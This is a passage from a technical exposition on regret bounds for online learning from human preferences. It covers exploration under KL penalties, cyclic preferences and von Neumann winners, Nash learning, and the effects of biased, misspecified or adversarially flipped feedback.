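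Wu and colleagues state their theorem with a factor of e^(1/β), but their proof ends with (4/β) e^(2/β+1). The smaller exponent is achievable because one of the two responses always comes from the reference policy. Whatever the other response is, the average squared error in the reward difference is then at least the variance of the errors under the reference policy, so that variance is also of order log(NT)/t. Since the regret depends only on the variance of the errors, the proof can convert this bound directly from the reference policy, which adds a factor of at most e^(1/β).

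### How large is the exponential factor?

The table shows both versions of the factor for rewards between 0 and 1.

| β | e^(1/β) | Factor in Wu and colleagues' proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,190 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 5.3 × 10^10 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 5.1 × 10^19 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^46 |

With rewards in this range, the learner can lose at most 2 units per round. At β = 0.1, the bound in the published proof is therefore uninformative for at least the first 26 billion rounds. Even with the smaller factor, the full bound, including 1/β and the logarithms, exceeds the largest possible loss over a million comparisons. OpenAI preferred smaller values of β, around 0.01 and 0.02.

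Rewards between 0 and 1 are also a mild case, since they imply that people never prefer one response to another more than 73.1% of the time. For a wider range, R_max/β replaces 1/β in the exponent, so doubling the range to 2 squares the numbers in the middle column.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs such a factor. An example with two responses shows that it does in the worst case. Suppose response A has reward 0, response B has reward 1, and the reference policy produces B with probability e^(−1/(2β)) and A otherwise. For small β, the best policy under the penalty almost always produces B, and its value is about 0.5 higher than the reference policy's.

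Until B appears, the record contains only comparisons of A with itself. These are consistent with the estimate that A and B are equally good, and a learner with that estimate keeps using the reference policy. B takes about e^(1/(2β))/2 rounds to appear, which is 74 rounds for β = 0.1, 11,000 for β = 0.05 and 36 billion for β = 0.02. The learner loses about half a unit in each of these rounds. If B is even rarer, the delay approaches e^(1/β), but the loss per round gets smaller. An optimistic learner would try B almost immediately, because B could still be good given the record.

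A strong penalty avoids this delay partly by making exploration less valuable. Suppose the reference policy gives 1,000 responses equal probability, and one response has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. At β = 1, the best policy raises the good response's probability from 0.1% to 0.27%, and a learner that never finds it loses 0.0007 units per round. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the probability to 96%, and a learner that never finds the good response loses 0.31 units per round.

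Simulations show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism on a problem with three prompts, three responses and direct ratings. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but optimism did better when the penalty was very weak. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods only at β = 1, where greedy sampling had slightly higher regret.

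### Logarithmic bounds and exponentially long failures

In Li and Yan's example from the previous section, VPO, which adds optimism to DPO, can lose at least half a unit per round for e^(R_max/β)/2 rounds. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic bounds, because the bound for greedy sampling also contains an exponential factor and would allow the greatest possible loss in all of those rounds.

The bounds for optimistic learners contain no factor exponential in 1/β, but they don't apply to VPO. They require feedback that reduces the uncertainty the bonus rewards, and VPO's comparisons may not reduce it.

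In Li and Yan's other example, a weak opponent nearly always loses, and the delay grows exponentially with R_max. The logarithmic bounds avoid this problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Extending the greedy bound to that example, with a reward range of 10 and β = 0.1, would give the bound a factor of at least e^100.

### When only the top-ranked response counts

Kang argues that KL-regularized regret can make greedy learning look slower than it is, because it requires the learner to get the probability of every response right. For applications that only use the learned reward to pick the best response, Kang proposes temperature-zero regret. In each round, this is the difference in true reward between the best response and the response that the current estimate ranks highest. In the wine-stain example, a learner that overrates B by 0.2 still ranks A first, so its temperature-zero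 regret is 0.

Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret of greedy learning stays below a fixed limit, however long learning continues. In this version, all the responses in a comparison come from the current policy. The theorem needs two conditions besides realizability:

- **A gap.** For almost every prompt, the best response must beat the second best by at least a fixed amount. This has to hold for every candidate reward function, not only the true one.
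- **Compactness.** For any desired precision, a finite number of candidates must approximate all the others, and the limit of any sequence of candidates must also be a candidate.

If two candidates differ by less than half the gap on every response, they rank the same response first. Compactness then implies that the candidates' top responses can differ in only finitely many ways. Any candidate that ever ranks the wrong response first therefore has an average loss above some fixed minimum, and it predicts people's choices worse than the true reward function does by at least a fixed amount, γ. The lemma on probability ratios guarantees that the learner's own comparisons keep revealing this difference, so the probability that a wrong candidate still fits the data best after t rounds falls exponentially with t. The total expected loss is then finite. Small errors in the rewards can still persist,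 so KL-regularized regret may keep growing.

The limit can be very large. For comparisons of two responses, it grows like e^(8B/β)/γ², where B is the largest absolute reward after shifting the rewards to average zero under the reference policy. Suppose the learner in the wine stain example has only two candidate reward functions, the true one and one with the rewards for A and B swapped. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the largest absolute reward is 1 and γ is 0.136, so Kang's formula gives a limit of about 700 million units of reward, although a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to tell the candidates apart. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 10^40.

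In Kang's simulation with six responses, temperature-zero regret stopped growing after roughly 100 rounds for β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. But Kang discarded 46 randomly generated problems before finding one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts. As with the earlier bounds that need a clear lead, this condition is harder to meet when the options are all possible texts. Kang argues that people may not reliably distinguish nearly equal answers, so the theorem should apply to responses that differ in ways people notice. Confusing nearly equal answers also adds very little regret, so greedy learning may do well even where the theorem doesn't apply.

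Temperature-zero regret also leaves out what people see during learning. At β = 1, a learner that knows the wine-stain rewards exactly still shows B or C a third of the time. Nobody can search all possible texts for the one with the highest estimated reward, so a developer would have to rank a limited number of samples.

### What the reference policy has to supply

The factor e^(1/β) allows for the worst possible reference policy. If the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least p, no policy can make a response more than 1/p times as likely, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The factor in the greedy bound then falls to 1/p, and the regret is of order

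(1/(βp)) log T log(NT).

In the earlier example of the six-year-old who asks why the sky is blue, the supervised model writes the best response only 0.1% of the time, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best policy gives that response at least half the probability only if β is about 0.175 or lower. At β = 0.175, the general factor e^(R_max/β) is about 91,000, but the factor based on coverage is 1,000.

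A language model gives almost any long text a probability far below 0.1%, so 1/p is too large to be useful when p is the probability of a whole text. The coverage measure q is more useful because it depends on how much candidate reward functions can disagree. If two candidates can differ on the best answer to the child's question and agree everywhere else, q is at least 1,000. If judgments of other everyday comparisons also determine that answer's reward, q can be much smaller. For a linear reward with d features, a well-chosen reference policy can have q of order d, however many responses there are.

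*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* also replaces the exponential factor with a coverage condition. It proves a greedy bound of order d⁴(log T)²/(βC_min), where C_min measures how well the available features cover all directions, so poor coverage makes C_min small and the bound large. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL penalty.

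Some evidence suggests that good responses are not extremely rare in practice. Zhao and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which sampling several responses from the reference policy and keeping the best one was competitive with full reinforcement learning on open-ended conversations. Reference models can also solve most of the problems in some mathematics tests if they get several attempts. A greedy learner can find a response that appears once in a hundred attempts. But these results only concern responses that the reference model already writes in a practical number of attempts. If the best response is much rarer and nothing the model usually writes resembles it, a greedy learner has to wait for it to appear by chance.

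## What happens if no single value explains people's choices?

A value model can fail even if each person's preferences are consistent. Most people may prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of rewards reproduces those choices. The learner can then fit the rewards that come closest, or it can look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Looking for such a policy makes sense for any preferences, but it takes more data, and the policy may have to choose among responses at random.

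### How sensible rankings form a cycle

Suppose a beginner asks how to take up running. Response S is short, D is detailed and W is warm and encouraging. Three people rank them:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who wants brevity | S | D | W |
| Ben, who wants accuracy | D | W | S |
| Cara, who wants a friendly tone | W | S | D |

Ana and Cara prefer S to D, Ana and Ben prefer D to W, and Ben and Cara prefer W to S. These majority preferences form a circle, so no rewards can match them. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that a population's preferences can be intransitive in this way even when each person's are transitive.

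If the learner sees each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, although the real splits are two to one. With equal rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy. If that policy writes S 70% of the time and the others 15% each, people would prefer W to its answers 59% of the time, but training on the fitted rewards would leave the policy unchanged.

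### What the fitted rewards measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, known as the Borda score. At the minimum of the loss, the fitted rewards r̂ satisfy, for every response y,

Σ P(y ≻ y′) = Σ σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)),

where both sums run over the other responses y′. The left side is the Borda score times the number of opponents. The right side is larger for responses with higher fitted rewards, so the two rankings agree.

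The theorem assumes that the learner draws pairs uniformly at random and can give each response any reward. Language models don't produce all responses equally often, and this can change the ranking. If annotators compare S with D ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks S first and predicts that 57% of people prefer S to W, although two thirds prefer W.

A response that beats every other one head to head can also lose on average win rate. Suppose three people rank the responses like Ana and two like Ben. S beats both D and W by three to two, so its Borda score is 60%. D wins 40% of the time against S and 100% against W, so its score is 70% and the fit ranks it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts such results among the known failures of reward fitting. D is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five rank S last.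 But the three people who agree with Ana could make S win by falsely ranking D last, which is one reason Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may misreport their preferences.

### Three kinds of winner

Now suppose two people rank the responses like Ana, one like Ben and two like Cara. Each row shows how often one response beats the others:

| Response | Against S | Against D | Against W | Borda score | Share in the von Neumann winner |
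|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | – | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| D | 20% | – | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| W | 60% | 40% | – | 50% | 60% |

A Condorcet winner beats every other response. This example has none, because each response loses to one of the others. The Borda winner is the response with the highest average win rate. Here that is S, even though 60% of people prefer W to S.

The von Neumann winner is a policy, possibly randomized, that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, it has to tie with each response. Against S, W wins 10 percentage points more than half the time and D wins 30 points less, so W must have three times the probability of D. Against W, D wins 10 points more than half the time and S wins 10 points less, so D and S must have equal probabilities. The result is 20% S, 20% D and 60% W.

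Dudík and colleagues treat the table as a game to prove that a von Neumann winner always exists. Two players each pick a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. Both players have the same options, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a strategy that wins at least half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always chooses it.

The von Neumann winner also has an advantage when the list contains copies of a response. With four copies of S, S's Borda score falls to 54% and W's becomes 56%, so W replaces S as the Borda winner. The only change to the von Neumann winner is that the copies share the 20% probability assigned to S.

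### Regret without rewards

Condorcet regret is the preference-based loss from the section on regret, averaged over the two responses shown. It requires that a Condorcet winner exist. Borda regret is the highest Borda score minus the average Borda score of the two responses. Regret against the von Neumann winner has at least two possible definitions, which can give very different results.

*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* measures losses against the von Neumann winner itself. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, instead use best-response regret, which compares the learner in each round with whichever opponent would beat its policy most often. In the five-person example, if both responses come from the same policy, the losses per round are:

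| Policy | Borda regret | Regret against the von Neumann winner | Best-response regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always S | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always W | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Von Neumann winner | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The von Neumann winner ties with every response here, so the middle column shows zero regret for good and bad policies alike. A learner that always answers D has zero regret by that measure, although 80% of people prefer S.

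Saha and Krishnamurthy conclude that the learner must randomize and that best-response regret must average over its random choices rather than use the responses it draws. Even the best fixed pair, S and W, loses 0.05 votes per round to an opponent that always answers W.

Dudík and colleagues use a weaker measure, policy regret, in which the opponent must keep one policy for all T rounds. A learner that answers S once, D once and W three times, in a fixed order, has no policy regret over the five rounds, because no single response beats it overall. An opponent that could change its response every round would beat it in every round.

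### Learning a winner for every prompt

When the game includes prompts, each player chooses a whole policy. Even with three possible responses to each of 100 prompts, there are about 5 × 10^47 deterministic policies, so the learner can't compare them one by one.

Dudík and colleagues' first method runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks a response, and the copy whose response is preferred receives a reward of 1 while the other receives −1. Suppose each copy's total reward is at most R below what any fixed policy would have earned against the same opponent. Adding these two bounds cancels the copies' own rewards, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. Any fixed policy's total reward against the copies, averaged over the two copies, is therefore at most R. With N candidate policies and K possible responses, policy regret over T rounds is of order √(KT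 log N). The method requires no model of people's preferences, and it works even if an adversary chooses the prompts and preferences. However, its running time and memory use grow in proportion to N.

The other two methods first collect comparisons of random pairs, then solve the game with a classification routine, a program that finds the policy with the lowest total loss on recorded data. They never list all the policies, but their regret grows like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. They also call the routine very often. With three responses and an error of 0.1, the formula for one method gives about 7 million calls before multiplying by log N, and the formula for the other gives about 66 million.

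Saha and Krishnamurthy reach a √T rate efficiently by assuming realizability. The learner must be able to represent the true win probability of every pair for every prompt, but these probabilities can contain cycles. The algorithm needs an online regression routine, which predicts each result before seeing it and keeps its total squared error low on any sequence. In each round, the learner does the following:

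1. It predicts a margin m̂(y, y′) for every pair, which is the chance that y wins minus the chance that it loses.
2. It finds probabilities p that satisfy, for every response y,

   Σ p(y′) m̂(y, y′) + 2/(γp(y)) ≤ 5K/γ.

3. It draws both responses independently from p, records a person's choice and updates the routine.

The first term in step 2 is the predicted margin of y against the learner's policy, so no response can have a large predicted advantage over that policy. The second term grows as p(y) shrinks, so the learner can make a response rare only if it predicts that the response will lose by a clear margin. The parameter γ controls how much the learner explores.

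The regret in each round, measured in margins, is at most γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error, plus 5K/γ. If the total squared error is at most E, the best γ gives a total regret of at most √(5KTE). For N candidate preference functions, E is of order log N, so the regret is of order √(KT log N), where N now counts functions instead of policies. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee sub-linear best-response regret, although low policy regret remains possible.

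The factor K still makes the bound useless when the options are all possible texts. In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Saha and Schapire (2025) use a regularized version of the game to extend the theory to continuous sets of responses, with regret of order √(dT). For K separate responses, their bound is of order K√T. Both results use an offline regression routine, which only has to fit a fixed dataset, as standard machine-learning software does. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) calls this a milder requirement, although for ordinary contextual bandits, the guarantees with such routines also require prompts to arrive independently from one distribution.

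The √(dT) rate looks better than the d√T rate that Li, Zhao and Gu proved unavoidable with unlimited responses. The two results are presumably consistent because the bound also includes the regression routine's error, which grows with d for linear models.

### Nash learning from human feedback

For language models, the von Neumann winner usually appears under the name Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a KL penalty for both players. The equilibrium policy then has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum for rewards:

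π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β) / Z(x).

The reward of a response is now its chance of beating the equilibrium policy, so π* appears on both sides of the equation and the learner has to search for it. In the five-person example with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 is 39% S, 17% D and 44% W. At β = 0.01, it is 22% S, 18% D and 60% W, which is close to the von Neumann winner.

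The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, mixes the current policy with the reference policy, works out how often each response would beat this mixture, and makes the more successful responses more likely. After T updates, the latest policy's divergence from the equilibrium is of order 1/T. Running two bandit algorithms against each other is less practical because it only gives a guarantee for the average of all their policies. To use that average, a developer would have to store thousands of language models and pick one at random for each answer. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that a similar method converges faster when a separate value for each response nearly explains people's preferences.

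In the 1/T rate, T is the number of updates, not human judgments, because the analysis assumes a known preference model, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. When the learner must estimate preferences from comparisons, the greedy method of Wu and colleagues also has logarithmic regret, with the same kind of exponential factor as for rewards.

### A model with room for cycles

The generalized bilinear preference model describes each response by d known features, as the linear reward model does, but multiplies the features of the two responses together:

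P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y′)).

The unknown d × d matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning swapping its rows and columns flips the sign of every entry. This ensures the two responses' chances of winning add up to one.

Two features are enough to produce the cycle between Ana, Ben and Cara. If S, D and W are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the only nonzero entries of Θ are 0.8 and −0.8, each response beats the next one around the circle 66.7% of the time. If one feature is constant, the model includes linear rewards as a special case. In general, Θ has d(d − 1)/2 unknown entries, which is 45 for ten features and about 8.4 million for 4,096, while a linear reward has only d unknown weights. Theorists reduce the number by assuming that Θ has a low rank, 2r, which leaves roughly 2rd numbers to learn.

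*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* proves that if the penalty is strongly convex, the regret in a round is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. Call the regret X, the estimation error E and the distance between the learner's policy and its best opponent D. Any policy wins half its games against itself, whatever Θ is, so estimation error affects the regret only to the extent that the opponent differs from the learner. To first order, X is therefore at most a constant times ED. Strong convexity also ensures that D² is at most a constant times X/β. Together, these bounds imply that X is at most of order E²/β.

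The greedy version estimates Θ from the record, plays the equilibrium policy for that estimate, and compares its response with one from an exploration policy. The greedy policy's regret is of order d⁴(log T)²/(βC_min). A second bound, d²√(T/C_min) up to logarithmic factors, doesn't depend on β and is smaller when the penalty is weak. Both bounds cover the greedy policy's regret but not the exploration policy's.

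The explore-then-commit version draws both responses from the exploration policy for T_0 rounds, fits a low-rank Θ, and then plays the resulting equilibrium for the remaining rounds. The squared error falls like 1/T_0, so the remaining rounds add about T/T_0 regret in total. Choosing T_0 to balance this against the regret from exploring gives total regret of order √T, or more exactly √(rT/β)/C_min². If the learner can't rely on the penalty, the regret per round falls only like 1/√T_0, and the best choice of T_0 gives total regret of order r^(1/3) T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3).

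All these bounds assume feature diversity, meaning that the exploration policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. C_min is the average squared size of the features in the least-covered direction. It can't exceed 1/d, so bounds that divide by C_min grow faster with d than they appear to. With ten features, β = 0.1 and a million rounds, the logarithmic bound is at least 190 million, far more than the learner could lose. The explore-then-commit theorem also requires at least about dr/C_min⁴ rounds. Even with the best possible coverage and r = 1, that is about 100,000 rounds for ten features and 10^18 for 4,096.

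According to the paper, developers already get varied responses by sampling from several models or at different levels of randomness. That makes some diversity plausible, but the features of real responses may still vary little in many directions. The assumption also gives the learner a good exploration policy, though finding one is much of the purpose of a theory of exploration.

### How often do people's choices form cycles?

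Kenneth May reported in 1954 that the majority choices of 62 students formed a cycle, which no single value per option can explain. The students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The first beat the second by 39 to 23, the second beat the third by 57 to 5, and the third beat the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen students, or 27%, also made circular choices individually. By contrast, a value model closely fitted the Vienna students' choices among six universities. Dudík and colleagues report that dueling-bandit problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice.

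Evidence about chatbot answers is much weaker. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but they tested for cycles in the judgments of language models, not people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also measures intransitivity in language-model judges.

Even a measured rate of cycles in people's choices could be misleading, because random choices produce cycles too. If people judge each pair of the wine-stain answers once, and the answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model still produces a cycle 12.7% of the time. With three equally good answers, it does so 25% of the time. To show that preferences are really circular, researchers need many judgments of each pair.

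Developers may also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive but approximates them with a Bradley-Terry model. Its pipeline corrects labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model, or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labeling, but it removes somebody's real preference if they come from people like Ana, Ben and Cara.

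*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested whether models can learn cycles, using artificial data in which one response beats three others and those three form a cycle. The models first learned which response was best, reaching 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle. A reward model could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. A general preference model with only two dimensions failed to learn the cycle. Such a model places responses on a circle, where each response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The best response can't beat all three others unless they fit within that half turn, and three responses in a cycle never do.

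### Is the general model worth the trouble?

A value model is much easier to use. Choosing among 16 responses takes 16 scores from a reward model, but 120 judgments from a preference model that compares every pair. The number of comparisons in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) also grows with the square of the number of responses. If people's choices fit a value model, the von Neumann winner is the response with the highest reward, so the general learner, which estimates preferences between pairs, has more to estimate but reaches the same answer.

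If no single value explains people's choices, the general learner may return a policy that few people would design on purpose. In the five-person example, the von Neumann winner answers D a fifth of the time, although 80% of people prefer S to D. Choosing at random may be acceptable for advice about running, but it would not be for conflicting medical instructions.

A general preference model also doesn't capture how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not see information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose omitting the grant benefits 80% of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 20% by 10 units each. Omitting it leaves users worse off by 1.2 units on average, but it is still the Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winner.

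The learner can sometimes avoid the conflict if the prompt includes the user's priorities. It can then give Ana S, Ben D and Cara W, and the cycle disappears. If one answer has to serve everyone, *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) proposes learning a separate value for each objective, such as brevity or accuracy, and combining them. The combining rule can range from a weighted average of the values to their minimum, and the paper's online method has sub-linear regret. Suppose S, D and W each score 3, 2 and 1 on the three objectives in some order, and a fourth response scores 2 on all of them. All four have the same average, but the fourth has the highest minimum. This approach requires annotators to compare responses on each objective separately, and somebody has to choose the combining rule.

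## What happens if the feedback is biased or the value model is wrong?

If raters are biased, a learner can meet its regret guarantee and still give people worse answers than it could. The guarantee covers the value that explains the raters' choices, which may not be the value the developer cares about. A reward model that can't represent what people value causes a different kind of loss, but in both cases the loss can continue at the same rate no matter how long the learner runs.

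### Zero regret and a permanent loss

Suppose a question has a short answer with a true reward of 1.0 and a long answer with a true reward of 0.8. Raters add 0.3 for length, perhaps because long answers look more thorough, so they value the long answer at 1.1. In the Bradley-Terry model they choose it 52.5% of the time, while unbiased raters would choose it 45% of the time. A learner with a good regret bound will eventually settle on the long answer and lose 0.2 of true reward in every round after that.

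| What the learner shows for 1,000 rounds | Regret by the raters' value | Regret by the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the long answer | 0 | 200 |
| Each answer half the time | 50 | 100 |
| Always the short answer | 100 | 0 |

The raters' preference for the long answer reaches twice its standard error after about 1,600 comparisons. Until then, a learner that shows both answers equally often loses 0.1 per round. Once it has learned what raters prefer, it loses 0.2 per round.

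The developer can't detect the problem from the comparisons alone, because unbiased raters would give the same ones if the long answer were actually better. Adding length as a feature of the reward model lets the learner estimate the total weight that raters put on length, but not how much of that weight is bias. To estimate the bias, the developer needs other evidence, such as whether users solved their problem.

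A regret bound therefore applies when people's choices follow the assumed model for some reward function that the learner can represent. It guarantees that the total loss in that reward grows more slowly than T, but not that the reward is the right one.

We can still limit the damage if we know how large the bias is. Let r̃ be the raters' value, and let ε be the most that bias can favor one response over another. For the truly best response y* and any response y,

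r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ [r̃(y*) − r̃(y)] + ε.

The bracket is at most the loss by the raters' value. Adding up over the rounds gives

true regret ≤ regret by the raters' value + εT.

Bounds with errors usually have this form, with one term that grows more slowly than T and another proportional to T times the size of the error. The second term disappears if the best response always leads by more than ε. If the short answer led by 0.4 instead of 0.2, raters would still prefer it, but only by 0.1. The learner would eventually find the right answer, but it would need about 16 times as many comparisons as with unbiased feedback.

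### When the reward model is wrong

Even with unbiased raters, a learner can keep choosing worse answers if its reward model leaves out something people value. The majority cycles in the previous section are one kind of mismatch between the model and people's preferences, and a missing feature is a simpler one. In the wine-stain example, people may also value a warning against hot water, for which the linear model has no feature. Two answers that differ only in the warning then get the same estimated reward, so the learner may keep showing the one without it. If the warning is worth 0.1, the learner loses 0.1 each round it does so.

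With many features, small errors can cause much larger losses. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the worst-case growth of regret when a linear model is wrong by up to ε:

d√T + ε√d T.

With ten features and an error of 0.01, the second term overtakes the first after 100,000 rounds and adds about 0.03 per round.

An example in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains the factor of √d. In it, m responses have nearly perpendicular feature vectors. One response has a high reward and the rest have a reward of 0. Because the feature vectors overlap slightly, a linear model that is right about the good response predicts small rewards for the others. Normally, the learner could use these small rewards to find the good response. But if they are all smaller than ε, the limit on the model's error, the true rewards can be exactly 0. The learner then has nothing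 to guide its search and must try the responses one by one.

The hidden reward can be as large as ε√((d − 1)/(8 log m)). With 4,096 features (d), a million responses (m) and a model error of at most 0.1 (ε), the hidden response can be 0.6 better than all the others.

The loss in this example stops growing once the learner has tried every response, so it is permanent only if there are too many to try. The learner can also tolerate more model error when the best response is clearly better than the rest. Suppose the best response leads by Δ and the model has d features. According to *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), the learner can do about as well as with a correct model if the error is well below Δ/√d, but regret can become linear once the error exceeds about that level. With ten features and an error of 0.01, the lead must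 be more than about 0.03, ignoring logarithms.

The worst-case error may also overstate the problem. *Adapting to Misspecification* replaces it with the error on the rounds the learner encounters, so a model that is wrong only about prompts that never come up does no harm. Developers can also use a richer model, which makes ε smaller but leaves more to learn.

These results are for numerical scores, and the reduction described earlier implies that duels are no easier in the worst case. None of the remedies works against the length bias, because showing the long answer more often only confirms the value the raters give it.

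### A limited number of false labels

A learner can do much better if only some of the labels are wrong. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study an adversary who sees both responses and the person's choice and can then flip the label, up to C times in total. For a linear reward with d features, their algorithm's regret is of order

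κ(d√T + dC),

up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can do better for every link function. (They use κ for the smallest slope itself, so it appears in the denominator of their bounds.)

A false label does the most harm when the learner knows little about the pair, because few other comparisons contradict it. Di and colleagues therefore give each comparison a weight of

w = min(1, α/u),

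where u is the uncertainty of the pair, as in the linear methods described earlier. Leaving out κ, one false label can now shift the estimate by at most α, and C of them by at most αC. With α = √d/C, the total shift is √d, about the same as the margin that the learner already allows for random noise.

The weights reduce the information the learner gets from uncertain pairs. When u is larger than α, the weighted square wu² equals αu. The weighted squares still add up to only about d log T, so the uncertainties in these rounds add up to at most about d log T/α, or √d C log T. Multiplying by the margin of √d gives the term dC in the bound. Without the weights, the learner would need, in every round, a margin that grows with C, and the bound would contain C multiplied by √T.

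With ten features and 10,000 rounds, 100 false labels double the regret bound, ignoring constants. After a million rounds, doubling it takes 1,000 false labels, which is only 0.1% of the total. If an adversary can flip a fixed share of the labels, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The algorithm also needs to know C, the number of false labels. If C is unknown, the developer has to choose a tolerance, and √T is a natural choice because it doesn't change the growth rate. If C exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee no longer applies. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that some such trade-off is unavoidable against an adversary who sees the learner's choice. An adversary who has to act before the learner chooses is easier to handle. In that setting, for a fixed list of options with a Condorcet winner, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves that regret grows more slowly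 than T whenever the total corruption does.

For the logistic link, Di and colleagues remove κ from the √T term but not from the term with C. An adversary can use its flips on lopsided pairs, where one surprising result greatly changes the estimated rewards.

Random mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. If 5% of labels flip at random, a win rate of p becomes 0.05 + 0.9p, so the better response still wins more than half the time. An adversary who flips the same share can reverse the preference when two responses are close. In the opening example, unbiased raters choose the short answer 55% of the time, so flipping slightly more than five of every 100 labels from short to long makes the long answer win.

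### Do more raters help?

Developers usually collect judgments from many people, and sometimes from reward models too. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyze what happens when M such sources judge the same pair in every round. One response comes from the learner and the other from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's response with probability p*_t, but source m prefers it with probability p_t^m. For each source, the total deviation is limited:

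Σ_t |p_t^m − p*_t| ≤ ω.

Regret here is the shortfall in the ideal judge's win rate against the reference policy, compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the reward model, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of √(T/M) + ω and a lower bound equal to the larger of √(T/M) and ω. For 10,000 rounds, the upper bound gives:

| Sources M | √(T/M) | Bound with ω = 10 | Bound with ω = 200 |
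|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 300 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 250 |
| 25 | 20 | 30 | 220 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 210 |

More sources average out random noise, but the bound can't fall below ω, so adding sources helps little once ω exceeds √(T/M). Using a hundred sources also requires a million labels.

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two possible responses. The ideal judge prefers one to the reference with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + ω/T. All the sources choose at random, which keeps their total deviation within ω. Their labels contain no information about which response is better, so the learner picks the wrong one about half the time and loses about ω/2 in total.

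Ignoring the deviations can be much worse. Shi and colleagues show that a learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can have regret of order ω√T, up to the maximum of T. With ω = 10 and 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 110 for a single source. Their own algorithm uses weights similar to those of Di and colleagues.

Shi and colleagues motivate their work with systematic, persistent differences between sources, but their bound grows more slowly than T only if the average deviation shrinks toward zero. The length bias doesn't shrink, because each comparison of the short answer with the long one deviates from the ideal probability by 0.075. After 10,000 such comparisons, the total deviation ω reaches 750, and adding more raters with the same bias doesn't change this.

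The bound does not account for biases that cancel. If half the raters add 0.3 for length and half add 0.3 for brevity, the short answer wins 54.9% of the time, nearly the same as the 55.0% with unbiased raters. The variety of the raters can therefore matter more than their number.

In multi-step tasks, the learner must also learn how its actions affect what happens next. Extra judgments of the same episode don't help with that, so Shi and colleagues' bound includes another term that grows like √T, however many sources there are.

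### Do people judge by reward or by shortfall?

The feedback can also mislead the learner if people judge behavior by a different criterion from the one the learner assumes. In multi-step tasks, the usual model assumes that people compare the total reward of two trajectories, or of short segments of them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far each choice falls short of the best one available. They call this quantity regret, but "shortfall" is less confusing here because regret also means what the learner loses over T rounds.

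An action's shortfall is the expected total reward lost by taking it instead of the best action, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. A segment's total shortfall is the sum of its actions' shortfalls, and the logistic function turns the difference between two segments' totals into the probability of choosing one over the other.

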